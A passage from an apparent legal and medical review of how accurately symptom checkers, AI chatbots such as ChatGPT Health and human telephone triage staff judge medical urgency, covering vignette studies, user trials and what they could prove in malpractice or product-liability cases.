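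The wording of the test cases also affects the results. Whoever writes a vignette usually knows the diagnosis, so the text tends to include the facts that point to it and omit the others. Kopka and Feufel complain that such cases are tidier than the vague worries people type in, and that some describe problems nobody would look up, such as mouth ulcers the patient has had many times before. A symptom checker may also ask about something the vignette doesn't mention. A clinician entering the case will fill the gap from experience, while a layperson may guess or skip the question, so the app may give them different advice.

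Researchers also have to decide how urgent each test case really is. Some use a panel of physicians, some rely on a single triage nurse, and some decide for themselves. Clinicians often disagree about urgency. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) had 50 clinicians sort 112 psychiatric cases into four levels of urgency. Two clinicians who read the same case chose the same level only 63% of the time. Malpractice law allows for the views of a respectable minority of clinicians, but a vignette study with one correct answer per case counts those views as wrong.

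Finally, tests use different urgency scales. Semigran's team used three levels, and later researchers often added a fourth for cases that need a doctor within a day. Each extra level adds another way to misjudge urgency, and researchers also have to decide which level fits advice like "go to an urgent care clinic".

### Ten years of testing symptom checkers

In the 2015 study, 15 of the 23 symptom checkers gave triage advice, which was right 57% of the time on average. They tended to err on the side of caution. The 11 apps in Schmieding's reanalysis over-triaged almost three times as often as they under-triaged, but they still missed 27 of 130 emergencies and recommended self-care for five of those.

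Schmieding and colleagues ran the same 45 cases through 22 apps in 2020. Median accuracy was 56%, little changed from 59% in 2015, but the apps now missed more than 40% of emergencies, about twice the earlier share. They also mistook fewer minor complaints for emergencies. The typical app seems to have become less likely to recommend urgent care, but no better at distinguishing urgent cases from minor ones. Part of this change may reflect which apps were on the market, because only eight appeared in both samples, and five of those had improved overall.

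Wallace, Chan and colleagues (2022) reviewed ten studies in *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* and found average triage accuracy between 49% and 90%. Apps usually did better on emergencies than on minor complaints, but not always. In a test on eye conditions, WebMD's symptom checker correctly judged the urgency of 39% of emergencies and 88% of other cases.

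Riboli-Sasco (2023), in *Triage and Diagnostic Accuracy of Online Symptom Checkers*, covered 13 studies of triage, several of which used real patients. The lowest average accuracy was 27%, for an app compared with the triage nurse at a Canadian emergency department. In a Hong Kong study based on emergency patients' records, Drugs.com under-triaged 24% of cases and FamilyDoctor 45%. Results were more favourable in another Canadian study, where patients who followed the app's advice would have made an estimated 55% fewer hospital visits, with possible harm from delay in 2–3% of cases. Riboli-Sasco also warned that people who worked for the developers had written several of the studies, and called for agreement on an acceptable rate of under-triage.

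The broadest comparison is by Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*. They reviewed 19 studies and asked how the software compared with people deciding for themselves. Individual symptom checkers scored between 11.5% and 90%, language models between 58% and 76%, and groups of laypeople between 47% and 62%. The averages by level of urgency are more informative (the ranges across studies are in brackets):

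| Care the case needed | Symptom checkers | Language models | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 75% right (57–100%) | 67% (50–87%) | 68% (58–79%) |
| Non-emergency visit | 70% (55–83%) | 94% (87–100%) | 71% (68–73%) |
| Self-care | 42% (0–74%) | 11% (6–17%) | 36% (25–47%) |

The language models' 94% on non-emergency visits is less impressive in light of the row below it, because the models leaned toward recommending a doctor's appointment. A system that did so for every complaint would score 100% on non-emergency visits and 0% on the other two rows. The models were also old, from the GPT-3 and GPT-4 generations. Three of the four studies of them used Semigran's vignettes or ones based on them, which helps explain why the scores were so close together. Some of those published cases may also have been in the models' training data.

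Laypeople did about as well as the software overall. Schmieding's group had already found this in *Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons*, where 91 American adults judged Semigran's cases. The adults were right 61% of the time and the apps 58%, although the apps caught 81% of the emergencies. Trials with users have tried to find out whether people decide better with an app than without one, which these comparisons don't test.

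Symptom checkers' scores vary so widely partly because the products are very different and partly because researchers count different things. Kopka and colleagues put the average triage accuracy of the apps in a 2020 study by Gilbert and colleagues at 26%, while Riboli-Sasco, Wallace and their colleagues put it at 90%. One app, Symptomate, appears to have scored 11.5% by one count and 97.8% by the other. The higher figures seem to count any safe advice as correct, while the lower ones require an exact match. An app that often sends people to a doctor too soon can therefore score much higher on the first measure than on the second, and its developer could truthfully advertise either number.

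### The ChatGPT Health study

Researchers led from Mount Sinai in New York started testing ChatGPT Health two days after OpenAI announced it in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) that it recommended less urgent care than needed in 51.6% of emergencies.

They began with 30 medical scenarios and wrote each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood tests and heart rate. They then varied four details in each of the 60 vignettes: whether the patient was Black or white, whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms, and whether something made it hard to get care. This produced 16 variants of each vignette and 960 answers in all. The chatbot had to answer with one of four letters, from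 A for staying at home to D for going to the emergency department now. They told it to rely only on the message and, if it would normally ask questions, to "still choose the best TRIAGE option".

Half the vignettes had a single correct letter, and the other half had two neighbouring letters that both counted as correct. Only four vignettes had D as their single correct answer, and they came from two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis. Each vignette had 16 variants, which produced 64 answers in total, and 33 of these (51.6%) recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

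ChatGPT Health chose the slower option in 28 of 32 answers about asthma but only 5 of 32 about ketoacidosis. The asthma patient was 36 and had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. In the version with measurements, the level of carbon dioxide in the blood had begun to rise, a warning that the patient's breathing might soon fail. ChatGPT Health repeatedly cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. All five of the slower answers about ketoacidosis came from the version with test results. The authors suspect that normal readings elsewhere in the results made the model less likely to treat the case as urgent, though with so few answers the pattern could easily be chance.

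After a reviewer for the journal pointed out how few emergencies there were, the authors tested four more, all with classic symptoms: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers. Adding these to the first two scenarios would lower the under-triage rate to 17%, and four more strokes would lower it further. Neither the original rate nor the 17% estimates how often the product misses emergencies in general, because the scenarios weren't sampled from the emergencies that users have.

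The number of answers also makes the study look larger than it is. The patient's race, sex and barriers to getting care made no significant difference to the advice. In the correspondence published with Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper, the reviewer therefore objected that the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times". Sixteen nearly identical questions about one asthma attack show that the failure is consistent, but they provide very little evidence about other emergencies.

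The choice of correct answers may have hidden other failures. For 12 scenarios, including appendicitis, a bleeding stomach and a brief interruption of blood to the brain, the authors accepted either the emergency department or a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Many doctors would want a patient with suspected appendicitis in hospital the same day. Stricter marking would have counted every answer that allowed a day or two in these scenarios as a missed emergency. So the 52% may be too high or too low, depending on which emergencies are considered.

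In the study, ChatGPT Health also over-triaged patients, recommending a doctor in 64.8% of answers about people who could safely have stayed at home. This figure also rests on four scenarios. In one, a young adult had bright red rectal bleeding, and the chatbot recommended medical care in 31 of 32 answers. The study counted monitoring at home as the correct answer, but few people would call the chatbot's advice reckless. For minor complaints, measurements cut over-triage from 95% to 34%, but most people at home do not have these measurements.

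Remarks from a friend or relative who played down the symptoms had a smaller effect than the published odds ratio of 11.7 suggests. In vignettes with two acceptable answers, 3.3% of the chatbot's answers differed from its baseline answer without such a remark and 13.3% did with one. Of the 40 answers that differed, only 21 recommended less urgent care, and 3 of all 480 answers to these vignettes fell below the lowest level of urgency the authors considered safe. In vignettes that had one correct answer and needed prompt care, the remark made no significant difference.

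A less publicised but probably more worrying result is that ChatGPT Health displayed its banner linking to a suicide crisis line for only four of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. In one scenario, the banner appeared in all 16 variants without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with normal results, although laboratory tests have no bearing on whether someone needs a crisis line. It also appeared more reliably for a patient who had no method in mind than for patients who did.

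### Would the chatbot do better in its own words?

A developer could object that real users don't ask a chatbot for a single letter or forbid it to ask questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters, and the results did not clearly support either side.

The results of the first experiment favoured the developers. The researchers wrote their own asthma case and tested five models on it, 25 times each per format. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency department when it had to pick a letter, but recommended emergency care every time when it could answer freely. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 lettered answers and all 25 free answers. An early version of the paper concluded that the format was causing the failures.

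The second experiment tested six models on the 60 original vignettes released by Ramaswamy's team, using four formats. These were the original prompt, the original wording without the instructions about how to answer, a rewrite in words a patient might use, and that rewrite with a demand for one letter. Two language models acted as graders, converting the free-text answers into letters. The table shows how many answers recommended the emergency department for the four vignettes behind the 52% figure, with two numbers where the graders disagreed.

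| Vignette | Original prompt, one letter | Original wording, free answer | Patient's words, free answer | Patient's words, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 1 or 5 of 6 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with test results | 12 of 12 | 5 or 6 of 6 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
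| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| **Under-triage rate** | **17%** | **35%** | **50%** | **21%** |

This time the models scored worse on emergencies with free text. Across all 60 vignettes the differences were much smaller, with accuracy between 79% and 84%, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew their earlier suggestion that natural conversation improves the models' performance.

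In the ketoacidosis case without test results, the typical free-text answer was that this looked like ketoacidosis and that the patient should check her blood sugar and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or she could not take them. The graders had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, and the scale had no letter for "today", so they often marked this as a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. All the free-text misses on these four vignettes were of this kind. A physician who checked a sample of the answers considered the ones on the two symptom-only cases appropriate and safe.

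Some of the 50% is therefore an artefact of converting a paragraph of advice into a single letter, but perhaps not all of it. When the same models had to answer the same message with one letter, they sent every ketoacidosis patient to the emergency department. In prose, which is what users get, they gave a softer, conditional instruction. Advice to check a reading first works for a diabetic who has a meter and is alert enough to use it. For someone who is confused or has run out of test strips, being told "go if" rather than "go now" could matter a great deal. Fraile Navarro and colleagues concede that their design cannot separate a change in the advice from a change in how the graders scored it.

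Answers to the asthma case without test results failed in every format. The dispute here is about medicine, because the physician who checked the answers disagreed that a patient who can still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler must go to the emergency department. If a court heard expert evidence from both sides, the developer might well show that a respectable minority of clinicians would have given the same advice.

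Another large gap in the replication is that it never tested ChatGPT Health, which was not available in Australia, where the researchers work. They could only look up its answers in the released data, where it had missed one of the four basic vignettes, before any variations. The product may have failed more often than the six models because of the format, or because it was a weaker system. Ramaswamy's team noted that it seemed to run on GPT-5 mini, a smaller and cheaper model than OpenAI's best. Weilnhammer and colleagues also cite a result on the same benchmark for OpenEvidence, a medical search tool for clinicians. It under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies, and all of these errors were in the versions without measurements.

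### Tests of newer models

Hua and colleagues designed CARE-BENCH for patients who reveal information gradually. They took 500 cases from medical conversations and similar sources and split them into stages. At each stage, the right response could be self-care, a non-urgent appointment, urgent care or asking a question. In results published in August 2026, 11 models responded to 269 of these stages in free text.

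The models missed between 6% and 86% of urgent cases, with HuatuoGPT-o1, an open medical model, missing the most. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable models in the test, missed 16% and 20%. These rates are not comparable with the 52% for ChatGPT Health, because CARE-BENCH's urgent category includes same-day care. Advice to be seen that day counted as a failure in the ketoacidosis case but would have counted as a success in CARE-BENCH. The test also had only 51 urgent stages, so each additional mistake raises a model's rate by about two percentage points.

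Hua and colleagues then repeated the test with a short instruction to be brief, safe and focused on what to do next. Ten of the 11 models improved on the main overall measure, but five missed more urgent cases than before. GPT-5.5's miss rate fell to 10%, while Gemini Flash Lite's rose from 6% to 20%. A developer that tuned its instructions to raise the overall score could make its product more dangerous without noticing.

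The models did worst when the right response was to ask a question because information was missing. They asked one only 19% of the time, or 34% with the instruction, and usually recommended an ordinary appointment instead. The nurse in the original example made much the same mistake when she settled on indigestion after two questions. The result also weakens the defence that a chatbot would have asked for the missing facts if the test had let it, because the models in this test could ask and mostly did not.

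GPT-5.5 helped to write the cases, sorted the answers into categories and was also one of the models tested. This overlap is a concern, although two human reviewers checked 120 of the sorted answers, and one agreed with 95% of the categories and the other with 85%.

In psychiatry the results for emergencies were better. Weilnhammer and colleagues gave each of their 112 cases to 15 chatbots in March and April 2026, in a message that contained every relevant fact. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%, and all 23 answers recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. The rate was 8.1% when the clinicians' ratings were the standard. Of the 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent, and the chatbots chose the right level only 20% of the time for cases that needed an assessment within a week. Two authors work for Microsoft, which sells a competing health assistant, and the lead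 author is a contractor there. Microsoft also paid for the clinicians' ratings.

The chatbots caught 96% of emergencies when Weilnhammer and colleagues asked for a one-sentence recommendation and 94% when they asked for a multiple-choice letter, so free text does not always produce more apparent misses. A single sentence leaves little room for conditional advice, which may explain why this test did not show the difference that Fraile Navarro and colleagues found.

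Both tests show a trade-off between missing urgent cases and raising false alarms. In CARE-BENCH without the extra instruction, GPT-5.4 Mini missed only 6% of urgent cases but raised a false alarm in 27% of the others, while HuatuoGPT-o1 raised hardly any false alarms but missed nearly all the urgent cases. In the psychiatric test, chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more. Most of them ranked the cases by urgency in roughly the same order and differed mainly in where they drew the lines between levels. A developer can move those lines, so it partly chooses its product's miss rate.

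It would help if chatbots reported low confidence when they were likely to be wrong. In the psychiatric test, confidence ratings were high in all 23 missed emergencies. ChatGPT Health's stated confidence was no better a guide after Ramaswamy and colleagues adjusted for case difficulty.

### What a test can prove about a product in use

A vignette study is good evidence that a product has a particular fault. ChatGPT Health gave the less urgent recommendation for the same asthma attack in 28 of 32 attempts, whatever the patient's race or sex. An injured user with similar symptoms could use that result to show that the bad answer he received was not an isolated error. The study would also be relevant to the duty to warn, because after it appeared in *Nature Medicine*, OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that the company didn't know about a problem with asthma.

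The same evidence may help show that a safer design was feasible. When test results were included, all six models in the replication sent the asthma patient to the emergency department every time they received the original prompt, whereas ChatGPT Health had done so in 3 of 16 attempts. OpenAI could answer that several of those models came out later, that a larger model costs more to run in a free product, and that a more cautious one would send more people to hospital unnecessarily. A jury could weigh these arguments about risk and utility.

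A vignette study cannot show how often a product fails its users. Kopka and Feufel say it measures "technical accuracy" and treat it as a first stage, before tests with users and then clinical trials. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real performance is unlikely to be better than 52%, because real messages are less complete and less organised than their vignettes. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that a real patient can also answer questions. Both arguments are plausible, but neither team tested its own. A good result also does not prove that a product is safe. The 0 of 128 for classic emergencies comes from four scenarios, which is far too few to establish a low failure rate.

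Results also apply to a particular version of a model. Ramaswamy's team ran its main test on 9–11 January and tested the four classic emergencies on 27 January, but could not be sure the model was the same both times. Most of the other 2026 tests reached the models through programming interfaces, without the hidden instructions and safety filters that companies add to their consumer products. Newer models have already followed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Of the 2026 tests, only the psychiatric one included GPT-4o, the model Winters used, and that test's results don't help determine whether GPT-4o should have suspected a blood clot.

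The man with tightness in his chest would have the same difficulty. The closest vignette in the ChatGPT Health study describes new chest pain on exertion, and the study's correct answer was to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which is nearly what the nurse told him. His pain came on at nine in the evening and may have had nothing to do with exertion, so an expert could distinguish the two cases. But his lawyer would be unwise to rely on the study's 52%, because the other side could cite that vignette to argue that the advice was right by the study's own standard.

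## Do people choose the right care when they use these systems?

Vignette tests assess only the system's recommendation. In real use, a person with chest tightness first has to describe it in their own words and then decide whether to act on the answer. Few researchers have studied those two steps. In the largest trial of chatbots to do so, people who used a chatbot chose the right level of care no more often than people who did not.

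### A trial with 1,298 people

Bean, Payne and colleagues ran the trial in the UK between August and October 2024 (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026). Three doctors drafted ten scenarios, including one about a student who gets a severe headache on a night out. They revised each scenario until they agreed on the right level of care, from five options ranging from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the agreed answers, listed the conditions each patient might have.

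The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults to four groups. Three groups had to consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and could send it as many messages as they liked. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service (NHS) website. Each person answered up to two scenarios, which gave 600 answers per group.

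When the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the cases were.

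The fall from 95% to under 35% concerns naming conditions, and a person can go to hospital without knowing what is wrong. For triage, the gap between the model alone and its users is smaller and depends on the model. GPT-4o alone chose the right level of care 64.7% of the time, well above its users, while Llama 3 alone was right 48.8% of the time, which was not significantly better than its users. The scoring required an exact match, so choosing the emergency department when the case needed an ambulance counted as just as wrong as choosing to stay at home. With 600 answers per group, the trial could have missed a true difference of four or five percentage points between chatbot users and controls.

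### Where the conversations broke down

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 91–99% when given the full scenario. Many users then left the correct suggestion out of their final answers. For every model, this second loss of accuracy was about as large as the first, or larger.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person with the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which a doctor would have asked about.

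The chatbots' suggestions were also hard to use. The chatbots named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were relevant. Users' final lists were shorter, but only 39% of the conditions on them were relevant, so people were barely better than chance at picking out the relevant suggestions. In two of the 30 transcripts, the chatbot started with a correct answer and added wrong ones when the user gave more detail. In two others, it focused on a single term, such as "Saudi Arabia", that had little to do with the problem. A chatbot gave one British participant part of an American phone number and advice to call the Australian emergency line.

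The best-known example involves two people who described the same brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only one of them had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic warning sign and probably explains the difference, though news reports presented the two messages as nearly identical. The advice to lie down was still bad, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, and a competent triage nurse would have asked how the headache began.

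Several users also asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which invited narrow answers. One explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others did better. One, given the kidney-stone scenario, noticed that Llama 3 had misread the symptoms, corrected it and reached the right conclusion. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji, a hospital doctor who works on diagnostic safety, blames both the users and the models, and adds that learning to draw a diagnosis from a disorganised, incomplete account is a central part of clinical training.

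### Would newer models help?

All three models in the trial are old. One of the researchers responds in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. This only partly answers the concern, because the main triage studies of newer models had no human users and so cannot show whether people now give a chatbot better information or make better use of its advice. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) found no overall improvement across 22 ChatGPT models, but it also tested them without users.

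No trial appears to have measured what care members of the public choose when they use the strongest models of late 2026. Syfrah reproduces the registry entry for a trial comparing people who use DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, with people who use a search engine, but that trial has no results yet.

Newer models might well give clearer answers, which would help with the second breakdown. The first breakdown depends more on whether the chatbot asks questions, and the models in CARE-BENCH, including some from 2026, rarely did.

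The age of the models matters less in a lawsuit, because the court has to judge the version the plaintiff used. Scott Winters used GPT-4o, and one of the study's ten scenarios was a pulmonary embolism, the condition that nearly killed him. But the participants discussed a written case with a model, whereas he consulted ChatGPT for weeks while his condition changed. The study supports a general claim that GPT-4o did not help people choose the right care, but it is much weaker evidence of how GPT-4o affected him.

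### A trial in which an app did help

A well-designed symptom checker may do better than a chatbot. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, gave each of 600 people in Germany one of 27 cases, based on descriptions that real patients wrote while deciding whether to seek care. Each participant chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care, saw advice from either ChatGPT or the symptom checker Ada, and then chose again. The table shows the percentage who chose correctly before and after seeing the advice.

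| Care the case needed | Ada, before | Ada, after | ChatGPT, before | ChatGPT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 64% | 82% | 68% | 91% |
| Doctor | 83% | 83% | 84% | 86% |
| Self-care | 13% | 37% | 16% | 8% |
| **All cases** | **53%** | **65%** | **55%** | **54%** |

Ada's advantage came almost entirely from people who had planned to see a doctor about something they could treat at home. ChatGPT made people more likely to see a doctor in such cases. Neither tool's improvement in emergencies was statistically significant, although both look large, and the percentages suggest that only about 22 people in each group had an emergency case. The trial is therefore decent evidence that Ada can reduce unnecessary visits, but weak evidence about missed emergencies, which matter more in court.

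The trial also did not test symptom entry, the stage at which many of the British conversations failed. Researchers entered the symptoms beforehand, and participants saw the finished results screen. Ada's structured questions might be an even bigger advantage when users have to describe their own symptoms, though users might also answer some questions wrongly. The researchers picked Ada because it was one of the best symptom checkers in earlier tests, so the result does not extend to symptom checkers in general.

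After seeing the advice, 73% of the Ada group and 83% of the ChatGPT group kept their original choice. Among those who were right at first and then received wrong advice, 8 of 29 Ada users and 14 of 36 ChatGPT users changed to a wrong answer. It is harder to tell how often correct advice fixed a mistake, because the paper's figures conflict. The paper reports that 170 people in the Ada group were wrong at first and got correct advice, but its accuracy figure implies that only 141 were wrong at first.

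In interviews with 24 other people, Kopka and colleagues found that confusing advice could make users more cautious. One participant felt sure a problem was not urgent until ChatGPT listed the worst possibilities first. Some people decided to see a doctor quickly when information conflicted, which is safe for them but adds to clinics' workload.

### Asking questions as part of the design

Product law judges a design by how people can be expected to use it. After the British trial, a developer would find it hard to argue that it could not foresee users leaving out symptoms. A design claim therefore fills a gap left by the pharmacist cases, because the man with chest pain can argue that the system's failure to ask about his symptoms is a design defect.

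Google's researchers have supplied some evidence that having a chatbot ask questions works. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested five versions of a chatbot on 13,917 Fitbit app users who had symptoms of their own. All five ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an old model. One version let the user guide the conversation, as in an ordinary chatbot. Two worked through the standard questions that doctors learn to ask, such as when the problem started, where it is and how bad it is. The last two chose their own questions.

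The researchers then checked whether the chatbot's top five suggestions included the diagnosis each participant reported getting from a clinician. All four questioning versions outperformed the user-guided one, by about 28% on average. Standard questions worked as well as model-selected ones.

This is useful to a plaintiff because the versions differed only in their instructions, so the safer design needed no new model. Breda and colleagues also write that all major consumer chatbots currently let the user guide the conversation, which a plaintiff could quote in a suit against Google over Gemini's health advice.

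A defence expert would point out several limits of the study. It measured diagnosis, not the care people chose. Only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis from a clinician, and clinicians reviewed 517 of those cases. People with crushing chest pain are also unlikely to have joined a Fitbit study. About 40,000 people enrolled, but only a third completed a conversation. If long interviews drove some users away, the results for those who stayed would overstate the benefit.

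*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four small studies with 163 people in total, who asked about their own health. Participants valued being asked questions by the chatbot, even when this delayed the answer by several turns. In a blinded comparison, they rated the chatbot that asked questions as more helpful than an ordinary one.

A more serious objection is that asking questions can delay care. A 58-year-old man with new tightness in his chest may be having a heart attack, and he should not have to answer six questions before the chatbot tells him to call an ambulance. His age and that symptom are probably enough to justify the advice. A sensible design would recommend emergency care as soon as the answers justified it, and keep asking only while another answer could change the recommended level of care.

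The developer could still argue that the user was partly at fault for leaving something out. That argument is reasonable if the user hid a symptom to test the chatbot, as one participant in the British trial seems to have done, but weak if the user did not know that the symptom mattered. People often ask for advice because they do not know which symptoms matter.

A careful developer also considers foreseeable users when deciding how to test. Bean and colleagues repeated their trial with GPT-4o playing the patient, and the simulated patients chose the right level of care 57% of the time, compared with 43% for real people. The simulated scores also poorly predicted which scenarios real users would find hard. Medical exam questions were no better a guide, since in several cases a model scored over 80% on questions about a condition while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. A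 developer that relied on exams and simulations would have missed how poorly real users did. The researchers paid participants £2.25 each, or roughly £3,000 altogether. Doctors' time and software cost extra, but a large company would struggle to convince a jury that it could not afford such a test.

### What would the person otherwise have done?

The developer can fairly point out that people also make mistakes without a chatbot. In the British trial, most of the control group chose the wrong level of care. If someone would have stayed at home anyway, a chatbot's advice to stay at home did not delay their care. A study that reports only how often users chose wrongly therefore cannot show how much harm the chatbot did.

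An average can also hide harm. Of the 1,000 users in the earlier example, 40 need the emergency department, and about 27 of them would go there without any advice if they matched the 68% average for laypeople in earlier vignette studies. If a chatbot persuaded four of the other 13 to go and four of the 27 to stay at home, the total would still be 27. A trial would find no effect, even though four people had missed emergency care because of the chatbot. The German trial shows that people change their decisions in both directions.

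The right comparison also depends on who is asking. The British control group had the NHS website, which is free and written for patients. An American might find worse information online, or might call a nurse line and get better advice. The comparison also changes over time. AI summaries were still uncommon in search results when the trial ran in 2024, but someone who uses a search engine instead of a chatbot today may still get an AI answer.

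Studies of real patients have not yet settled whether people choose the right care after using these systems. Cheng (2026), writing for the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues of how patients' plans changed after they used an AI symptom checker and what care they then received. Patients became less uncertain and used care more appropriately. A patient's earlier plan is a good starting point for estimating what they would have done without the symptom checker, although people do not always do what they plan. Kopka and colleagues describe an earlier field study in which symptom checkers seemed to make problems feel less urgent to users, but its researchers could not go back to the cases to check whether the lower urgency was justified.

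Google's AMIE, a chatbot that interviews patients, has also had a trial in an American clinic. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), 100 adults described their symptoms to it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Human supervisors watched every conversation and never had to stop one, which is reassuring about the conversations. But the study had no comparison group and every patient already had an appointment, so it could not show whether the chatbot would have kept anyone away from a doctor.

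Winters says that ChatGPT kept him at home, but a participant in *More than Decision Support* (2026), a study in which patients kept diaries of their chatbot use, promptly sought care after consulting two chatbots about an ear problem. Both had called it serious and recommended an immediate examination. Cases like hers rarely reach a court or a newspaper, so lawsuits are a poor guide to how often chatbots help.

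More field evidence may come from Apple, which released a health chatbot in November 2026 as part of a research study (ABC News, *Apple launches an AI health chatbot as part of a research study*, 2026). The most useful data would be simple to collect. Before showing any advice, a developer could ask consenting users what they plan to do, unless their symptoms already call for an ambulance. Some participants in the Fitbit study received a follow-up after two weeks asking about their diagnosis, and a similar message could ask users where they went for care, when they went and what the doctors found.

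## How often do human triage staff err, and how does malpractice law judge them?

Telephone triage, in which a nurse advises callers on whether to go to hospital, is the closest human counterpart to a chatbot's health advice, because the nurse cannot see or examine the caller. If a court judges a chatbot's advice as a professional's work, it will probably compare the chatbot with these nurses, and the developer will want to show that they make mistakes too.

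Published estimates of how often human triage staff underrate urgency range from 0.04% to about 90%. Courts have never needed to settle which estimate is right, because in a malpractice case they decide whether one person handled one call properly.

### Real callers and actors

Huibers, Smits and colleagues (2011), in *Safety of telephone triage in out-of-hours care*, reviewed research on the phone lines that people ring when their doctor's surgery is closed. They counted a call as safe if staff had not underestimated its urgency in a way that could harm the patient. Staff handled 97% of calls from real patients safely, and 89% of calls from patients with highly urgent problems. But in ten studies where actors called pretending to have urgent problems, staff handled only 46% of the calls safely. Individual studies ranged from 9% to 100%.

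*Quality of clinical aspects of call handling* (Derkx, Rethans and colleagues, 2008) shows how staff can go wrong. Actors trained for the study made 357 calls to 17 Dutch out-of-hours centres, using seven scripted problems, and no centre reported spotting one of the calls. Six of the scripts came in pairs that differed by a single answer. In one pair, a parent says a five-year-old boy has been vomiting and asks whether to give him paracetamol. In one version there is nothing more to find out, while in the other the boy fell that afternoon and has a swelling on the back of his head, which the parent mentions only if asked about an injury.

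Staff chose the right level of care in 58% of calls. That is barely better than the 57% they would have scored by telling every caller to stay at home without asking a single question, because four of the seven scripts needed only advice on care at home. In the 153 calls where the caller needed to come in that evening, staff said so 17 times (the results for the separate scripts imply only 13).

The staff asked 21% of the questions that a panel of family doctors had called obligatory, or about two or three questions from lists of nine to fifteen. The nurse who asked the man with chest tightness two questions was therefore fairly typical. The staff also gave only 40% of the recommended advice on self-care and on when to call back. Advice on when to call back, known as safety-net advice, matters most when the first decision is wrong.

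Asking more questions would not have prevented every error. One Friday evening, a member of staff learned that a caller with a nosebleed also had several new bruises and suspected a blood problem, but recommended seeing a doctor the following week. The centre that asked the largest share of obligatory questions, 42%, was no better than the others at choosing the right level of care. A chatbot could also ask good questions and still give the wrong advice in response to the answers.

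None of the scripts described a patient who needed immediate care, so the study does not show how these staff would have handled an obvious heart attack. Derkx and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that staff are much more accurate when a case is plainly urgent.

### One helpline, two very different error rates

Denmark has had two out-of-hours telephone systems since 2014. In one region, family doctors answer the calls themselves. In Copenhagen, nurses answer most calls using decision-support software, and physicians from various specialties take the rest. For *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage conducted by general practitioners* (2020), Graversen, Christensen and colleagues had 24 experienced doctors listen to 1,294 recorded calls without being told who had answered them. The table shows how often these reviewers thought the decision was clearly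 wrong.

| Who answered | Urgency too low | Urgency too high | Average call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family doctors | 7.3% | 4.3% | 2 min 57 s |
| Nurses with software | 3.7% | 9.1% | 4 min 44 s |
| Other physicians | 6.1% | 8.2% | 4 min 1 s |

The nurses under-triaged about half as often as the family doctors and over-triaged about twice as often. The study cannot separate the effect of the software from the effects of training or how the nurses' service was run. Counting the reviewers' milder criticisms, under-triage rises to 10% for the nurses and 18% for both groups of doctors. Only one reviewer heard each call. Reviewers tended to judge people with their own background more leniently, which could not help the nurses because all the reviewers were doctors.

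Gamst-Jensen, Lippert and Egerod (2017), in *Under-triage in telephone consultation is related to non-normative symptom description*, studied the same Copenhagen helpline two years earlier and put its under-triage rate at 0.04%, roughly a hundredth of the reviewers' figure. The gap reflects how they counted under-triage. Using hospital and ambulance records, they included a call only if the helpline had not offered a visit, someone then rang for an ambulance within two hours, and the patient went into hospital. This excluded patients who waited three hours before ringing again and those who died at home. They acknowledge that this definition may be too strict to estimate the true rate.

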